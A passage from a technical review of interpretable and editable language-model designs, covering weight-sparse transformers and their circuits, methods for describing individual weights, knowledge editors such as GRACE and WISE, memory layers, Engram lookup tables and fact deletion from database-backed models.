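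Basu and colleagues suggest that the edits failed because the concepts contribute very little to the model's activations, noting that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01. But this leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts above that level, close to the 32 that the module is designed to use for each token. A percentage this high would therefore be expected even if those few concepts mattered a great deal. A fairer test would use the instruction-trained version of the model on a task it does well, and include repeated unedited runs to measure how often its answers change anyway.

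## Sparse networks and separate memories

Steerling-8B adds its named concepts after the last transformer layer. Two other designs change the layers themselves. Weight-sparse networks have so few connections that a person can trace some of them one by one. Networks with separate memories store part of their knowledge in entries that an engineer can change without altering the other weights.

### Training with most weights at zero

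In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code, with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, so it cannot spread a concept across many dimensions. They started with a dense model. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, reducing the number they kept over the first half of training.

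They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to end a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task. A node is a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The search freezes all other nodes at their average values and stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

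### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as the "key", which determines where it attends, and the second's as the "value", which is the content it copies.

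Suppose the opening quotation mark has a key of 5, the 20 other tokens have keys of 0, and the last token multiplies each key by 1. The mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88, and the model predicts the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues tested whether circuits like this were sufficient and necessary for the task. The model still did the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average, but did very badly when they deleted only the circuit's few nodes. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network in total, and this task uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

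A circuit for closing nested lists passed a harder test by correctly predicting mistakes that nobody had looked for. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones at that length. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit treats the list as flat. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

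### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A researcher who repeated the work on small models trained on simple stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked readable. But the pruning could also find circuits for tasks the model had never learned. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

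Pruning could also change how the model did a task. In sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged…", the model should continue with "her", which refers to the first person. The researcher pruned on sentences where the two people had different genders. A circuit can get all of these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none. Some nodes also had a different meaning in the pruned model than in the original.

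Most of these experiments set deleted nodes to zero, while OpenAI replaced them with their average values, which gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. It fits the finding from parameter decomposition that a small circuit can give the right answer only because the search also deleted the parts that would have counteracted that answer. Testing a circuit on inputs unlike those used for pruning, as OpenAI did with long lists, gives better evidence of faithfulness than making the circuit smaller.

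### Describing one weight at a time

Another way around the problem is to study what each weight does across all of the training data instead of looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero at a time and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions to predict when the weight matters. One function, for example, returned "true" on the words "import" and "from".

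To score a function f, they deleted the weight everywhere except where f was true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_deleted − L₀)

L₀ is the original loss, L_deleted is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L_f is the loss with it restored where f is true. A second test restored the weight only where f was false, which should recover almost nothing. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it where f is false lowers the loss only to 2.009, the recovery is 0.1. A description passed if the recovery was at least 0.75 where f was true and at most 0.25 where f was false, and if f was true on no more than half of all tokens.

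The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing description. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
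| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, since the two story models have the same architecture. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. The percentages depend on which language model writes the functions, although the ranking of the four models does not. Some weights may lack a reliable description because nearly all the functions used only one token or its neighbours, so they could not express an idea such as "refers to a person".

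Descriptions of weights can be more precise than neuron labels. For example, one neuron in the code model activates on numbers, and some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers while others matter for two or three digits. But a description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Cost, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that training still calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros. The team also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed both problems as unsolved.

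OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second approach with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with a pair of translators before every attention and MLP block. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training penalizes translation errors. It also passes inputs through part of one model and then the rest of the other, and penalizes final predictions that differ from the dense model's.

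An engineer can then make a change in the sparse model, where the parts are easier to read, and translate it to the dense model. Gao and colleagues took a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single". The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the dense model responds to the translated direction, but it could still compute the type of mark in a different way.

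In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B, instead of training a second model. Each unit between A and B then has only a few connections in and out. When the replacements were equally accurate, the method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders did, and its circuits had fewer active connections. It worked on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but in those tests the team replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in the smallest GPT-2, after training the nonzero values further.

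### Fewer active neurons, and experts

A network can also have ordinary weights but few active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the 8 strongest stay active on each token. In a test of neuron descriptions where guessing scores 0.5, the model's neurons scored 0.87. Neurons in a dense model with the same loss scored 0.61, and those in an equally wide dense model scored 0.67. The improvement therefore came mostly from sparsity rather than width.

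Mixture-of-experts models use only a few experts for each token, but this does not separate the concepts within an expert. Nearly all the weights inside an expert are nonzero, and many of its neurons can be active at once. An engineer can use the routing to see which experts processed a token, which narrows the search for a concept. However, changing an expert's weights can affect all the text the router sends to it.

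### Saving corrections beside the model

Sparse networks make computations easier to follow, but a developer who only wants to correct a fact could store the correction separately. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) introduced GRACE, a method that adds a list of corrections to one layer without changing the model's weights. Each correction has a key with a radius and a replacement for the layer's output. The key is the activation that enters the layer on the prompt the model got wrong, and the replacement is trained to lead to the right answer. When a new activation falls within the radius of its nearest key, the model uses that key's replacement. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

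If a new correction is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead of adding an entry. If the answers differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. For example, if two such keys are 1.5 apart and the first had a radius of 1, both radii become 0.75. A rewording 0.9 away from the first key then no longer gets that key's correction, though it did before.

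Deleting an entry restores the original behaviour in the region it covers, which can undo several corrections at once. When tested on a small question-answering model, GRACE stored 1,000 corrections in 137 entries, an average of about seven per entry. The model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.56 respectively.

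GRACE's main weakness is handling reworded prompts. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared editors on Llama 2 7B after 1,000 sequential corrections, using scores where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Corrected prompts | Rewordings | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT (mass-editing version) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

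WISE writes corrections into a copy W′ of one MLP matrix W. It calculates ‖(W′ − W)k‖, the size of the change the copy would make to the layer's output for neuron activations k. If this value is larger than the smallest value among the corrected prompts, the model uses the copy. Training keeps the value high for corrected prompts and low for unrelated ones. An engineer can delete all the corrections by discarding the copy, but the corrections are not stored as separate entries within it. *MEMOIR* (2025) comes closer to separate entries by assigning each correction its own subset of columns in a matrix that starts at zero.

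These scores may overstate how well both methods work, because two editors of this kind did badly when Yang and colleagues let edited models answer freely. The methods also need more storage as corrections accumulate. *LadderEdit* (2026) keeps a compressed version of every correction and restores the detail only where tests show that the model needs it.

### Memory layers

A memory layer is part of the model from the start. It replaces an MLP with a large pool of slots, each with a trained key and value. For an input x, the layer computes a query q(x), finds the slots whose keys match it best, and adds up their values:

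y = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_k v_k

The weights s come from a softmax over the matches. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a pool of a million slots in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 32 slots per token in each of four heads.

To write a fact, they train only the values of slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. Their score for a slot is

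(share of the new text's lookups) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text, and b is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that gets 1% of the lookups but appears in only 9 batches scores 0.046. One that gets 5% but appears in every batch scores 0, so it stays fixed. It probably helps with something general, such as grammar.

They taught the model 1,000 facts one after another, training at most 500 memory slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters, which also forgot less than it did with full fine-tuning.

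Deletion is harder, because a typical fact involves 100 to 500 slots and other facts may use some of them. An engineer who saved the slots' values before the fact was written could restore them, but this would also erase any later facts written to the same slots. For a fact learned in pretraining, there are no earlier values to restore.

### Lookup tables for phrases

Some recent models look up memories directly from the words in their input. DeepSeek described one such system, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). In one experiment, it removed 17 of a model's 72 routed experts and used their parameters for a memory table of 5.7 billion parameters. According to *Memory Grafting* (2026), Engram takes the last few tokens at each position, such as "Space Needle", and uses a fixed formula to convert them into row numbers in several tables. It joins the vectors in those rows,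 and a gate uses the current activation to set how much of the result to add. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses a memory that conflicts with the context and tends to open for names and fixed phrases.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has 196 billion parameters in such tables. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can fetch rows from ordinary computer memory before the layer needs them.

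Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, correct facts by changing only these rows. As in ROME, they first find a change to the memory vector that makes the model give the new answer, but they do so for several wordings at once. They then divide the change among the rows by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Here uⱼ, a row of U, is the change to row j of the memory. A records which wordings use which rows, B contains the change each wording needs, and λⱼ is larger for short or common phrases. Suppose an engineer is correcting Alex's employer, and one wording uses the rows for "of Alex" and "employer of Alex", with λ set to 1 and 0.1. If that wording needs a change of 1, the "of Alex" row changes by 0.08 and the "employer of Alex" row by 0.83. The total is 0.92, and most of it is in the row that is less likely to affect other statements about people called Alex.

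On CounterFact, the method scored 99.5% on new facts, 97.0% on rewordings and 85.2% on neighbouring facts, down from 86.8% before editing. The next best method on rewordings scored 67.1% there. On questions that take several steps, models that reasoned in writing were nearly three times as accurate with this method as with the strongest alternative. Subtracting the saved changes would undo an edit made alone. Emptying a row is riskier because every text with that phrase uses it, and the formula may send other phrases to the same row.

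A table is also useful for editing only if the model relies on it. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models that learned to ignore their tables. After training, the models' gates let through at most 1.4% of the memory on average, and the developers removed the tables with almost no loss in performance. The models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens, which may have made the lookup redundant.

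### Deleting facts from a database

The cleanest way to separate facts from a model's weights is to store them as readable text. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes limited memory language models, which learn during pretraining to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. An entry might read "United States – capital – Washington, D.C.". When the model looks up a fact, a search adds the closest entries to its context. An engineer writes a fact by adding an entry, and deletes it by removing that entry and any others that state the same fact using different names.

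*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) checked 12,228 such deletions. With the database search switched off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With the search on, it did so 0.7% of the time using the original database and 13.6% of the time using a database with many related entries. For example, an entry about the seat of government can still lead to Washington after someone deletes the entry for the capital. Before any deletions, the model had answered only about a third of questions correctly with that second database, so roughly two-fifths of its correct answers survived.

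The 0.11% is encouraging but does not prove that the weights lack the facts. A model trained to look everything up may do badly without its database even on facts its weights contain. A stronger check would be to fine-tune the model on some deleted facts and test it on others, as researchers have done with unlearned models.

### What a store can hold

All of these stores work best for facts and exceptions, because something recognisable in the text, such as a name or a particular question, can trigger the right entry. A concept such as negation, or "this request is harmful", has no such trigger because it can apply to any subject in any wording. Many layers also use it in different ways. Adding an entry for one harmful request would correct the model's response to that request and perhaps a few similar ones, but not to others.

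The memory layers show the same division, since Lin and colleagues avoid changing the slots that appear in nearly all text. They tested only factual learning and leave open whether the method could teach a skill such as coding. Cai and colleagues note that switching off Engram's memory severely damaged factual recall but left the model largely able to understand and reason about information in the prompt. Those abilities depend mainly on the ordinary layers, so an engineer who wants to change a concept involved in them still has to find and edit it in those layers.
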